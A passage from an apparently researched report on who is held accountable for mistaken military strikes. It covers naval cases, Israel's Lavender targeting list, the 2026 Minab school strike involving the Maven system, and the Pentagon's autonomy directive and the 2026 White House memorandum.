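Collisions seem to matter more than service at sea, which does not explain the difference because the Vincennes and the McCain were both warships. An officer from the destroyer USS Fitzgerald, which had lost seven sailors in a collision two months before the McCain's, also pleaded guilty to dereliction. The Truman's captain lost his command after a collision that injured nobody. Officers who mistakenly fired weapons generally fared better, though the secrecy over the Gettysburg makes this uncertain.

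Treating navigation errors and mistaken shots differently is defensible. Navigation has settled rules, and a captain in peacetime can usually slow down or call for help. In combat, hesitation may kill the crew. Crowe argued that commanders therefore need some latitude, and punishing every mistaken shot might make captains reluctant to fire at real missiles. This argument is stronger for the last minutes before the Vincennes fired than for the Kabul strike.

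Other explanations fit these cases almost as well. The victims' nationality may have mattered, since the McCain collision killed American sailors, whose families sat in the courtroom, while the Vincennes and the Afghan strikes killed foreigners. But the Patriot crews who killed an American pilot were not prosecuted either, so nationality cannot be the whole explanation. Attitudes may also have changed between 1988 and 2017.

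Five cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations. All five were notorious and involved American forces. Publicity may have made superiors harsher than usual, or more protective, as when it gave Crowe a reason to oppose Lustig's letter. The cases don't show how often commanders are punished after less famous failures, or after near misses that never reach the press. They do show that a commander can bear full responsibility and receive anything from a medal to a criminal conviction. The Navy did not announce a penalty in any of the three naval cases for anyone who had designed, bought or approved the equipment. It may have imposed some privately, but other officials deciding whether to approve a system could not learn from them.

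## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

The captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg each had to judge an aircraft that their crews were tracking at that moment. Armed forces now also use decision-support systems to draw up long lists of people and buildings to attack. The software influences which targets reach the officer who approves strikes and how much time the officer has for each. Israel's war in Gaza and the American war against Iran are the best-reported examples, though most of the detail about both comes from anonymous officials.

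### What intelligence officers said about Lavender

*'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They described a program called Lavender that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program was trained on data about known militants to identify people with similar features, such as sharing a messaging group with a militant or changing phones often. It marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

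According to these officers, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that about 90% of those people belonged to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the list. Staff did not have to examine why the program had marked someone. They often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said that the army would accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

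The 10% error rate in this account is the share of marked people who were not militants, so it avoids the flaw in the developer's misleading "98% accuracy" from the earlier example. If that rate held for the whole list of 37,000, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. But the rate depends on who counts as a militant, and one officer complained that the training data had included civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. It is also not publicly known how many people on the list the army attacked.

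The Israeli army replied that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people staff could attack. It said it used no AI system to identify or predict who was a militant, and that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

The army's reply is partly compatible with the officers' account, because a directive can require an independent examination and staff can still complete it in 20 seconds. But the two sides contradict each other on whether Lavender predicted who was a militant. The six officers agree on the main points, which is good evidence of what happened in their units but weaker evidence about the whole army. Outsiders can't check either version without the sample, the scores and the approval logs, none of which the army has published.

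If the officers are right, the short review was a choice. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working ten-hour days could finish in under three weeks. The army may not have had 100 analysts to spare, but generals made that staffing decision, not the officer with the list.

That officer had little more real control than Simpson's sailor holding down her button, but the commanders who approved the list had a great deal. They knew the error rate from their own sample, so they could foresee this kind of wrongful strike, and they could have demanded checks that would have revealed some of the wrong names.

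### What accountability followed in Gaza

No discipline over Lavender is publicly known. That is unsurprising, since the army denies the practice that would call for it.

The army acted much faster after a strike that had no reported connection with Lavender. On 1 April 2024 its drones killed seven workers from the aid group World Central Kitchen, six of them foreigners. Within days the army announced that officers had broken procedures and wrongly believed the convoy carried gunmen. It dismissed a major and a reserve colonel and reprimanded three senior officers, including the general in charge of Southern Command. Israeli commanders can therefore discipline even senior officers for a mistaken strike when they choose to.

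Israeli military investigations seldom seem to end in a finding of fault. In 2025, Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, reviewed 52 incidents that the Israeli military had said it was investigating or would investigate. In 46 of them (88%), the military had closed the case without finding fault or had reported no outcome. The incidents included abuse of prisoners as well as air strikes, and the group relied on English-language news reports, so the figure is only a rough guide to what happens after a targeting error.

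In November 2024 ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former Defence Minister Yoav Gallant, mainly over starvation and other deprivation of civilians. The judges also found reasonable grounds to hold both men responsible, as civilian superiors, for intentional attacks on civilians, but said the prosecutor's material supported this for only two incidents. As in the Bemba case, prosecutors needed to identify particular attacks, which they cannot do from Lavender's error rate.

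### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a U.S. Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The intended target was an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base beside the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, describes three hits in rapid succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room.

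Counts of the dead differ. NPR reported at least 165 civilian deaths (Michigan Public, 2026), and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175. Iran's government spokeswoman told the Russian state agency RIA Novosti that 168 pupils and 14 teachers and other staff had died, 182 in all (*Хегсет*, 2026). The counts differ most on the number of children killed, which The Decoder puts at about 120. In July the Associated Press (2026) wrote that there was still "no final accounting" of what had happened.

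### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building had once belonged to the base. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. None of this was secret, and Just Security notes that the school had been online for years.

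The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to the U.S. military, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which ran the war, used that outdated data to create the strike coordinates, people briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026).

In 2019 an intelligence analyst flagged that the building had become a school, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder. The systems involved did not communicate with each other, and the note never reached the database from which officers later took the target. A letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) gives a different account, in which the analyst's concerns "were not heeded" and officials continued to revalidate the school as a military target.

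If a supervisor read the note and did nothing, that person is to blame for neglecting a clear chance to save the school. If nobody could see the note, the fault lies with whoever built or bought two systems that could not exchange a correction. The revalidations are troubling in either case, because reviewers confirmed the entry after the school had opened. They may have checked only that the record was complete, without looking at a new image.

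Press accounts also described target vetting as optional. In American practice, intelligence staff vet a target by checking the information behind it before a commander approves it. A lawyer also reviews targets, but Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's old label would not have revealed the error. This second check, like the Patriot crew's identification query, depended on the same bad information as the first.

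The last chance to catch the error came just before the war. Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that both of the military's target databases clearly showed that officers had to update information on Iranian targets before using it. But Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets quickly, so analysts first updated those that seemed to threaten American forces most, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries, some ten years old, remained unchecked. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and approved the strikes.

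This account rests on three anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not confirmed it. If it is accurate, the commanders' best excuse is lack of time, but that excuse is weak. The base had been in the same place for years, the United States had chosen the date of the attack, and a target that ranked low because it posed little immediate threat could have waited until someone looked at a recent image.

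The commanders who controlled the strike had been warned only that entries of this age were unreliable, not that this building was a school. That warning made this kind of error foreseeable. The 2019 analyst knew about the particular error but had no control over the strike. The Pentagon as an organisation therefore knew enough to spare the school, even if no individual with the power to cancel the strike did.

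### The disputed part of the Maven Smart System

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find targets and choose weapons. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior U.S. officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify high-priority targets in Iran. The system included Anthropic's language model Claude. According to earlier reports summarised by The Decoder, the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

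Whether it suggested the school is much less clear. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published within weeks of the attack, cites sources who attributed the error to people. Just Security reports that officials thought the error was unlikely to have originated with AI, but that investigators were examining whether AI tools had repeated the outdated label or failed to flag it. The label predated the war, and a person or an older program could have assigned it.

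Later reporting partly supports the opposite view. In October, Bloomberg's sources said the inquiry had found three causes: intelligence errors, outdated satellite photographs and overreliance on AI. Xinhua's *伊朗小学遇袭事发近8个月 美国“仍在调查”* (2026) relays this finding without explaining what the overreliance involved.

These accounts need not conflict, because a program can contribute to a mistake it did not originate. Maven may have taken the DIA's label and presented the building among hundreds of properly checked targets, so that staff assumed someone had checked this one too. Just Security has raised the concern that software could have "laundered" the old error in this way. If so, engineers should make the software display the age of its data. Alternatively, Maven may never have handled the school, but may have produced so many other targets that analysts had no time to review the old entries.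 In that case, commanders should approve no more targets than their staff can check. The public evidence does not establish that either happened.

Figures on Maven's general accuracy do little to settle the matter. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites numbers published in 2024 that put it at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures measured accuracy in recognising objects in images, and the software may have changed in the two years since. The difficulty in Minab was different, because an analyst or a program could easily have recognised the playground if given a new picture.

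### An inquiry without a published result

President Donald Trump told reporters on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran", but offered no evidence, according to ProPublica. The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated video of a Tomahawk striking beside the school. Only the United States was known to be using Tomahawks in the war. By 11 March officials were telling reporters that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation. NPR's source said investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike.

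The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. Lawmakers say this officer submitted a first version of the report in April to Central Command, the headquarters that had approved the strike. On 19 May, the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).

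Lawmakers then tried to make the Pentagon release the report. In June senators moved to block Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon submitted it, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Reuters' *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July. About two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. Kaine separately asked how analysts can report doubts about a target and what happens once they do, and requested answers by 14 August.

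That month CNN's Zachary Cohen reported, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the military had not completed the three-stage damage assessment it normally conducts after a notable strike. Analysts finished the first two stages within a week, and these indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third stage, DIA analysts usually examine all the relevant intelligence to work out what happened, but by early July nobody had ordered it.

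Cohen's sources linked the omission to a 2025 episode in which the DIA used a third-stage review to conclude that American strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear capabilities, which contradicted the president. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. A U.S. official gave Cohen a more innocent explanation, that the independent investigation was supposed to replace the third stage. One of Cohen's sources replied that the military could have done both at once, and the official disagreed.

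The official also said the report needed more work because the failures went back years and involved many layers. That is plausible, given the 2019 note. But Cohen's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews and let only a handful of officers see them while the war continued. Other commanders were still choosing targets from the same databases. A general who knew in April that old entries were reaching the strike list could have warned them without deciding who was to blame.

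By September, press accounts had described the analyst's note, the unconnected systems and the bypassed warnings, but the Pentagon had published nothing. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that the final report was nearly complete and that the military planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections. Five days later, in the latest official statement, Hegseth responded to a reporter who asked what he would say to the families. He said the investigation was continuing and "when it's time to release it, we will" (transcribed by the journalist Aaron Rupar, 2026). The elections have since passed, and neither a release of the report nor any discipline over the strike is publicly known.

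### Who could face charges

Just Security considers the attack on its face a breach of the law of armed conflict because the school was a civilian building, although the United States excuses attacks based on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is military. Just Security also sees a breach of the duty to take feasible precautions. It argues that relying on years-old data is hard to defend for a building that never moved and that anyone could view in commercial satellite images.

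A war crime conviction is unlikely on the known facts. Nobody appears to have realised that the building was a school, and an honest mistake of fact normally rules out intent. This could change depending on the launch times of the three missiles, which nobody has published. If an officer learned after the first hit that children were inside and could still have stopped the other missiles, the mistake does not excuse the later strikes. It still excuses all three if the crew had launched them before anyone could see the result.

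Just Security also doubts that command responsibility applies, because no evidence showed that commanders had received a specific warning about the school. It says the Rome Statute requires that a commander knew or consciously disregarded clear information, but that test applies to civilian superiors. CNN's later report of bypassed warnings would help a prosecutor meet the lower standard for military commanders. Spadaro's objection is a more serious obstacle, because the officers who entered the coordinates probably committed no crime for which a superior could be held responsible.

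Just Security argues that dereliction of duty under U.S. military law is the most realistic charge, because American targeting doctrine requires current data. A commander who saw a warning that the data was out of date and approved the target anyway would have to explain why. The commander might argue that they had authority to waive the update and used it under pressure from Washington. A court would then have to decide whether waiving the update for a fixed, low-priority target was careless.

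The charge applies only to people in uniform. It could be brought against an officer at Central Command but not against a civilian DIA analyst who revalidated the entry, an official who bought the unconnected systems or an engineer at Palantir. Prosecutors who relied on it alone would concentrate the penalties on people at the end of the chain, although much of the neglect happened earlier.

### AI as an excuse

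One worry is that officials will blame the software for such strikes and nobody will be held responsible. So far, officials have not used AI as their main excuse for the Minab strike. Trump first blamed Iran. In July he conceded to Fox News that old intelligence or a mistake might have been responsible, but he cast doubt on images of American missile fragments by suggesting they could be "AI generated".

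People outside the government were quicker to blame the targeting software, and Semafor thought this showed that the public will judge deaths caused by automation differently from deaths caused by humans. Blaming the software would have been convenient for everyone who had handled the building's entry since 2016. The old label, the lost note and the bypassed warnings would all remain without Maven, and together they are enough to explain how the missile hit the school.

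A finding of "overreliance on AI" could still become an excuse if the report stops there. Someone trusted the software more than its data justified, and that person may have been following orders or training. A useful report would state what, if anything, Maven displayed about the school, who decided that staff could act on it without a fresh image, and what the developers had told them about the age of the data. Without those details, readers would not know whose decision needs to change.

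The Israeli army says that its analysts make the targeting decisions in Gaza, which makes them responsible rather than the software. If they really had 20 seconds for each name, they risk becoming a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they had little chance to prevent, should the army ever hold anyone accountable.

### One commander for years of mistakes

The opposite worry is that the Pentagon will eventually remove one officer and close the case. Cooper is an obvious candidate under the doctrine of full responsibility, even though he did not lose the 2019 note, set up the databases or revalidate the school every year. If he alone lost his post, the DIA would have little reason to change how it handles analysts' doubts, and the next commander would inherit the same list.

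But these earlier failures do not excuse whoever bypassed the warnings. The wrong entry that reached Central Command came with a notice not to trust it. Those who ignored the notice made a separate decision, with more information and much more time than the Patriot crews had. If CNN's sources are right, relieving them would be fair, provided that superiors also examine who pressed them to produce targets so quickly. The decision to cut the offices meant to prevent civilian harm was also made above Central Command.

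An older case shows that penalties can reach the people responsible for selecting a bad target. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because intelligence officers had used an outdated map to locate a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times reported in April 2000 that the CIA, which had proposed the target, had dismissed one officer, reprimanded six managers and praised another officer who had questioned the target beforehand. The penalties were narrow for an error that several agencies had failed to catch, but they did not fall on the aircrew, who could not have known about it.

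The embassy bombing also makes the failure in Minab harder to excuse. When the American envoy Thomas Pickering explained the bombing to the Chinese government in June 1999, he said the agencies were giving new priority to keeping their databases current. Almost 27 years later, the officials responsible for those databases could not have been surprised that an outdated entry might send a missile to the wrong building.

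So far the Pentagon has not publicly held anyone responsible for the Minab strike, so it has not made anyone a scapegoat. But the children's families have no official account of why the school was on the target list, and officers elsewhere have no published correction to learn from. A long chain of failures is a good reason for an inquiry to take months, but not for the headquarters that approved the strike to keep the report.

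## How the Pentagon's autonomy directive assigns responsibility

Much of the neglect behind the Minab strike happened years before the war, among people who would never approve a strike. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, assigns duties to people equally far from the battlefield. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and the version in force is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires developers, testers and senior officials to find out how a weapon behaves before a commander has to answer for what it does. The better they do this, the more the commander can foresee, and the fairer it is to hold the commander fully responsible.

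The directive's stated aim is to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The 2012 definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covered only force "resulting in damage". The 2023 definition drops those words, so it also covers a missile that narrowly misses a friendly jet. The definition is less clear about strikes based on mistaken beliefs. The officers who approved the Minab strike intended to hit that building, so the strike counts as unintended only because they did not mean to hit the children inside.

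The Pentagon aims to reduce such errors to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" but does not promise to eliminate them, and the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. An under secretary oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Jenks pointed out that the commander who receives the weapon is left with whatever level of risk other people accepted.

### Duties from the developer to the operator

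The directive divides the work among a dozen offices. The table lists the main duties, roughly in the order they affect a weapon.

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Military services and Special Operations Command | Design and test the weapon, arrange legal reviews, write instructions for its use, and train and certify operators |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Oversee standards for testing during development |
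| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer | Issue guidance on testing AI in weapons |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Oversee standards for realistic testing, and judge whether weapons under the office's oversight meet them |
| General Counsel | Provide guidance on significant legal issues |
| Under Secretary for Policy | Oversee the policy and take part in both senior reviews |
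| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Develop joint doctrine and training |
| Combatant commanders, such as the head of Central Command | Use each weapon in keeping with its design, tests, training and approval |
| Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapon | Act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement |

Most of the directive's duties fall on people who never use the weapon in battle. It therefore spreads responsibility much more widely than the Navy's rule that a captain's responsibility is absolute. But it assigns duties to offices, whereas British and Australian policy requires officials to identify a responsible person. It also applies only to organizations within the Pentagon, so a contractor that writes the software has duties only under its contract and other laws.

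Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Commanders can therefore limit where and when a weapon attacks even if they can't predict which target it will select. The services must also watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests. Filler's algorithm would have needed new tests because it was trained in cities and used in the countryside.

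This testing is supposed to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will behave as expected, but the directive does not define how much confidence is sufficient. A weapon that makes an average of one unintended engagement per 100 trials still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent trials without an error. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without an error. Few weapons programs could run that many live trials, so testers rely partly on simulation, which the directive encourages for software changes. But simulations can omit enemy tactics that their designers did not anticipate.

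The duties still help show who is at fault after an error. A commander who uses a weapon in conditions its testers never examined has broken a fairly clear rule. If the commander stayed within those conditions and the weapon failed in a way that competent testing would have revealed, the developers or testers are more to blame. If the tests were good and the commander was careful, perhaps nobody is at fault.

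### Human judgment and appropriate care

The directive's best-known rule requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." This is mainly a rule for designers. A weapon's design can allow careful judgment even when a commander gives the operator no time for it.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not make clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats at the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. That defense is reasonable, since a ship's crew facing incoming missiles can't deliberate as long as officers who have followed a car for eight hours. But the vagueness makes it hard to show afterwards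 that anyone exercised too little judgment. Senior officials have to decide what level is appropriate for each weapon they review, but the public does not know what they decided.

Human Rights Watch also noted that the 2023 version says weapons "will" allow judgment, while the earlier version said "shall". A Pentagon official said at a briefing that the change only followed the department's style guide. It probably matters less than the missing definition, especially since there is no penalty under either wording.

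Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive a human operator has "always been in the loop". The phrase does not appear in the 2023 text, which allows weapons that choose their own targets once activated. The official may have meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon, but the public would reasonably take it to mean that someone approves every target.

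The directive requires people who use the weapon to do so with "appropriate care." The same duty applies to a general who authorizes its use, a colonel who directs it and a sergeant who operates it, although the general can refuse the weapon altogether and the sergeant may only be able to switch it off. In principle, a breach of this duty could support a charge of dereliction. A prosecutor would have to show what care was appropriate, which is much easier if the accused ignored a specific safety rule than if they only trusted the weapon too much.

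The directive requires clearer screens and controls than operators had in some of the earlier cases. Screens must clearly show which actions the weapon will perform, which the operator must perform, and the weapon's status. The controls must include clear procedures for turning the weapon's functions on and off. The sailors on the John S. McCain lacked that clarity about who was steering, though the directive does not cover a ship's steering.

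### Which weapons need senior approval

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it.

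At the first review, officials check that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and comes with plans for realistic tests. Lawyers must also have done a preliminary review. At the second review, officials check that this works in practice. They must verify that operators and commanders are adequately trained and apply that training, that someone is monitoring for changes, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct faults.

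These reviews could do a lot for accountability, because they create a small group of senior people who vouched for particular facts. If a weapon later hits the wrong target because nobody told its crew about a known fault, investigators can ask those officials what training they examined. But many weapons never go through the reviews. The directive exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected
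- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against very fast or very large attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets
- weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, under the same two conditions
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The exemption for defending bases would probably cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, despite the deaths in 2003. There are good reasons for the exemption, since armed forces have decades of experience with such defenses and a long approval process could leave crews exposed. The rules on design, testing and training also still apply. But supervision is least reliable when attacks are very fast or very large. Simpson's sailor, facing a thousand incoming drones, would be supervising a weapon that the directive did not require any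 senior official to review.

Any of the four officials can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". A waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon, review its legality and use it with care. But the directive sets no time limit on waivers and does not require anyone to announce them.

A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This rule works well enough when engineers release a new version. It is harder to apply to the weapon in Jenks's example, which adds to its own target library as it loiters, because each addition may be too small to count as substantial.

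Whether a weapon needs approval also depends on how the Pentagon intends to use it. Just Security cites the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can recognize and track targets by themselves. The company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", who can intervene, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to decide whether to attack each target. If so, forces were using a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. A weapon with no mode intended for autonomous attacks needs no senior review, even if engineers could make it capable of them.

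The service developing the weapon submits it for approval if necessary, and can ask a working group of officials whether approval is needed. Once the weapon is in use, combatant commanders must ensure that nobody uses or modifies it outside the exempt categories without approval. A commander who saved time by removing the operator's decision would therefore break a specific rule, which is a much firmer basis for blame than a failure to take "appropriate care".

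Some cases fall between the categories. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for the tanks individually and their attack breaks the law of armed conflict, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible. If Spadaro is right that weapons are not subordinates, command responsibility would be a poor fit, and a court would have to ask what the commander foresaw when launching the drones.

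Under the directive, an operator can select a "particular formation of enemy tanks", but a model of tank does not count as a specific target group. Drones that attack any tank of the right model are therefore selecting their own targets and need senior approval. The directive does not specify how long tanks that have scattered still count as the same formation.

### Software outside the weapon

The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". On the ordinary reading, this excludes decision-support software such as Maven and the program used by the hypothetical colonel whose strike killed a family. The directive would therefore set no standard for testing her program.

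The boundary is odd because the directive covers some of the same functions when they are part of a weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon may find potential targets, point them out to an operator and rank those the operator has selected. Its developers must test those functions under realistic conditions and train the people who use them. If a separate program at headquarters draws up the target list and an ordinary missile hits the target, the directive does not require that testing or training for the program.

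The directive requires rigorous testing of AI inside a weapon, and testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. NOTUS therefore goes too far in reporting that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific tests for it. The criticism is much fairer for AI outside the weapon. The Pentagon's AI principles apply there, including the one that personnel remain "responsible for the development, deployment, and use" of AI, but a commander can't learn from that principle how often a program is wrong.

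One defense of the boundary is that a person still decides on every strike the software proposes. Treating every program that handles intelligence as a weapon would also send a huge number of ordinary databases to a few very busy officials for review. But the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that a person's approval is enough, especially when that person has little time or nothing independent to check.

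*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. That could bring programs like Maven under the directive. But it might not have helped in Minab, where the wrong label was in a conventional intelligence database. If a rule covered the targeting software but not its data, a commander could still be relying on ten-year-old information, however well the software had been tested.

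Just Security raises a related problem with "agentic warfare", a term the company Scale AI uses for AI that plans and carries out actions in several steps. Such a system might gather intelligence, propose a plan and pass instructions to other programs. The directive's categories describe how one weapon selects its targets, so it is unclear which one would cover this system. The UK Ministry of Defence already tells its teams to look for failures that arise between programs, whereas the American directive has testers mainly study how each weapon behaves.

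### No penalty and little public record

The directive sets no penalty for an official who approves a poorly tested weapon or a commander who uses one carelessly. It also has no procedure for investigating unintended engagements, which the services handle through their ordinary inquiries and discipline. Although the directive spreads duties widely, the most formal penalties still fall on people in uniform. The vice chairman and the commanders are subject to military law, but a court-martial would not ordinarily try the under secretaries, who are civilians.

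The directive is better at requiring fixes to a weapon than at assigning responsibility for it. After the first operational tests, the testing director decides what data the services must collect, and further changes must go through appropriate tests. Before the weapon is fielded, officials must confirm that engineers can quickly correct unintended behavior. But the directive does not require anyone to tell the public, the victims or even other commanders what went wrong.

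The public does not know how many systems senior officials have reviewed, whether they have ever refused one, or how often they have used the waiver. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the U.S. military does not currently authorize offensive, fully autonomous weapons. It found no reports of their deployment and no Pentagon statement ruling it out. The directive's text permits such weapons if the senior officials approve them.

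The 2023 rewrite changed little about the approvals. In the Pentagon's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) wrote that the directive's core "remains unchanged". Breaking Defense, a military news site, reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and the new working group but no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, who conducted the aircraft-identification experiments with Kahn, was then the Pentagon official responsible for the update. According to Breaking Defense, he told reporters that senior reviewers would still be "ultimately making the call". The working group supports those reviewers but does not take over their responsibility.

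The reviewers depend on good tests, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation's office oversees the most realistic ones. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Eight years after the shootdowns, this office still found gaps in Patriot crews' expertise. The final budget may differ, and the services run many tests themselves. But the services also want their weapons approved, so an outside office is useful for reporting findings they would not welcome.

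The Pentagon has also cut the offices meant to prevent civilian harm. These offices have no seat of their own on the directive's working group, so the cuts do not directly change the senior reviews. The cuts could still leave reviewers less well informed. Testers can measure how often a program misidentifies a truck, but they need information from real strikes to learn who was in the misidentified trucks.

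### What the White House ordered in 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, and ordered annual reviews after that. The update must ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and no new version was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 text remains the one to use. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so the Pentagon may keep some of the new rules secret.

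The memorandum's section on accountability is narrowly worded. It says commanders, directors and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable for ensuring that these obligations are met", referring to the obligations in the two preceding sentences. Those sentences bar agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and require their use of AI to respect civil liberties and the privacy of American citizens. The section does not mention mistaken strikes, civilian deaths abroad or the law of armed conflict.

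Small Wars Journal (2026), a publication on irregular warfare, also interprets the clause as linking commanders' personal accountability to speech, bias and surveillance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) is broader. It calls accountability "a central pillar of AI adoption" and describes a chain of command that runs from voters through the president to the soldier. Someone who read only the fact sheet might think Trump had made commanders answerable for everything their AI does.

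Commanders were already answerable for that under the doctrine of full responsibility, and the memorandum does not change this. Another section requires AI systems to operate "in accordance with applicable laws", which presumably include the law of armed conflict. But that requirement applies to agencies in general, and the sentence about commanders does not refer to it. The memorandum also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government or its officers, so a victim's family could not sue under it after a mistaken strike.

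The White House requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies, unless the head of the agency grants an exception. An exception can last no longer than a year, and the agency head must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The 2023 directive sets no such time limit or reporting requirement for a waiver that lets an autonomous weapon skip senior review.

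The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter a military AI system without the government's approval. The memorandum followed a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to remove contractual limits on using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Liang describes the Pentagon's response as unprecedented coercion. The Pentagon is reasonably concerned that a supplier could shut off a system during a battle. But if the government alone decides how to use a model, the supplier is harder to blame for a use it advised against. The supplier can still be at fault if it misrepresents how the model performs.

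A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with "the human operator and the chain of command". This statement goes further than the directive by covering decision-support software as well as weapons, but it omits the developers, testers and reviewers to whom the directive gives most of the work. If it became the whole policy, the people whose job is to make a system's behavior foreseeable would be less accountable.

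Other changes in 2026 aim to make the Pentagon faster. In July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems who would report directly to senior leaders (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). A November memo is meant to reform slow approvals for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons would probably qualify for the directive's defensive exemptions anyway.

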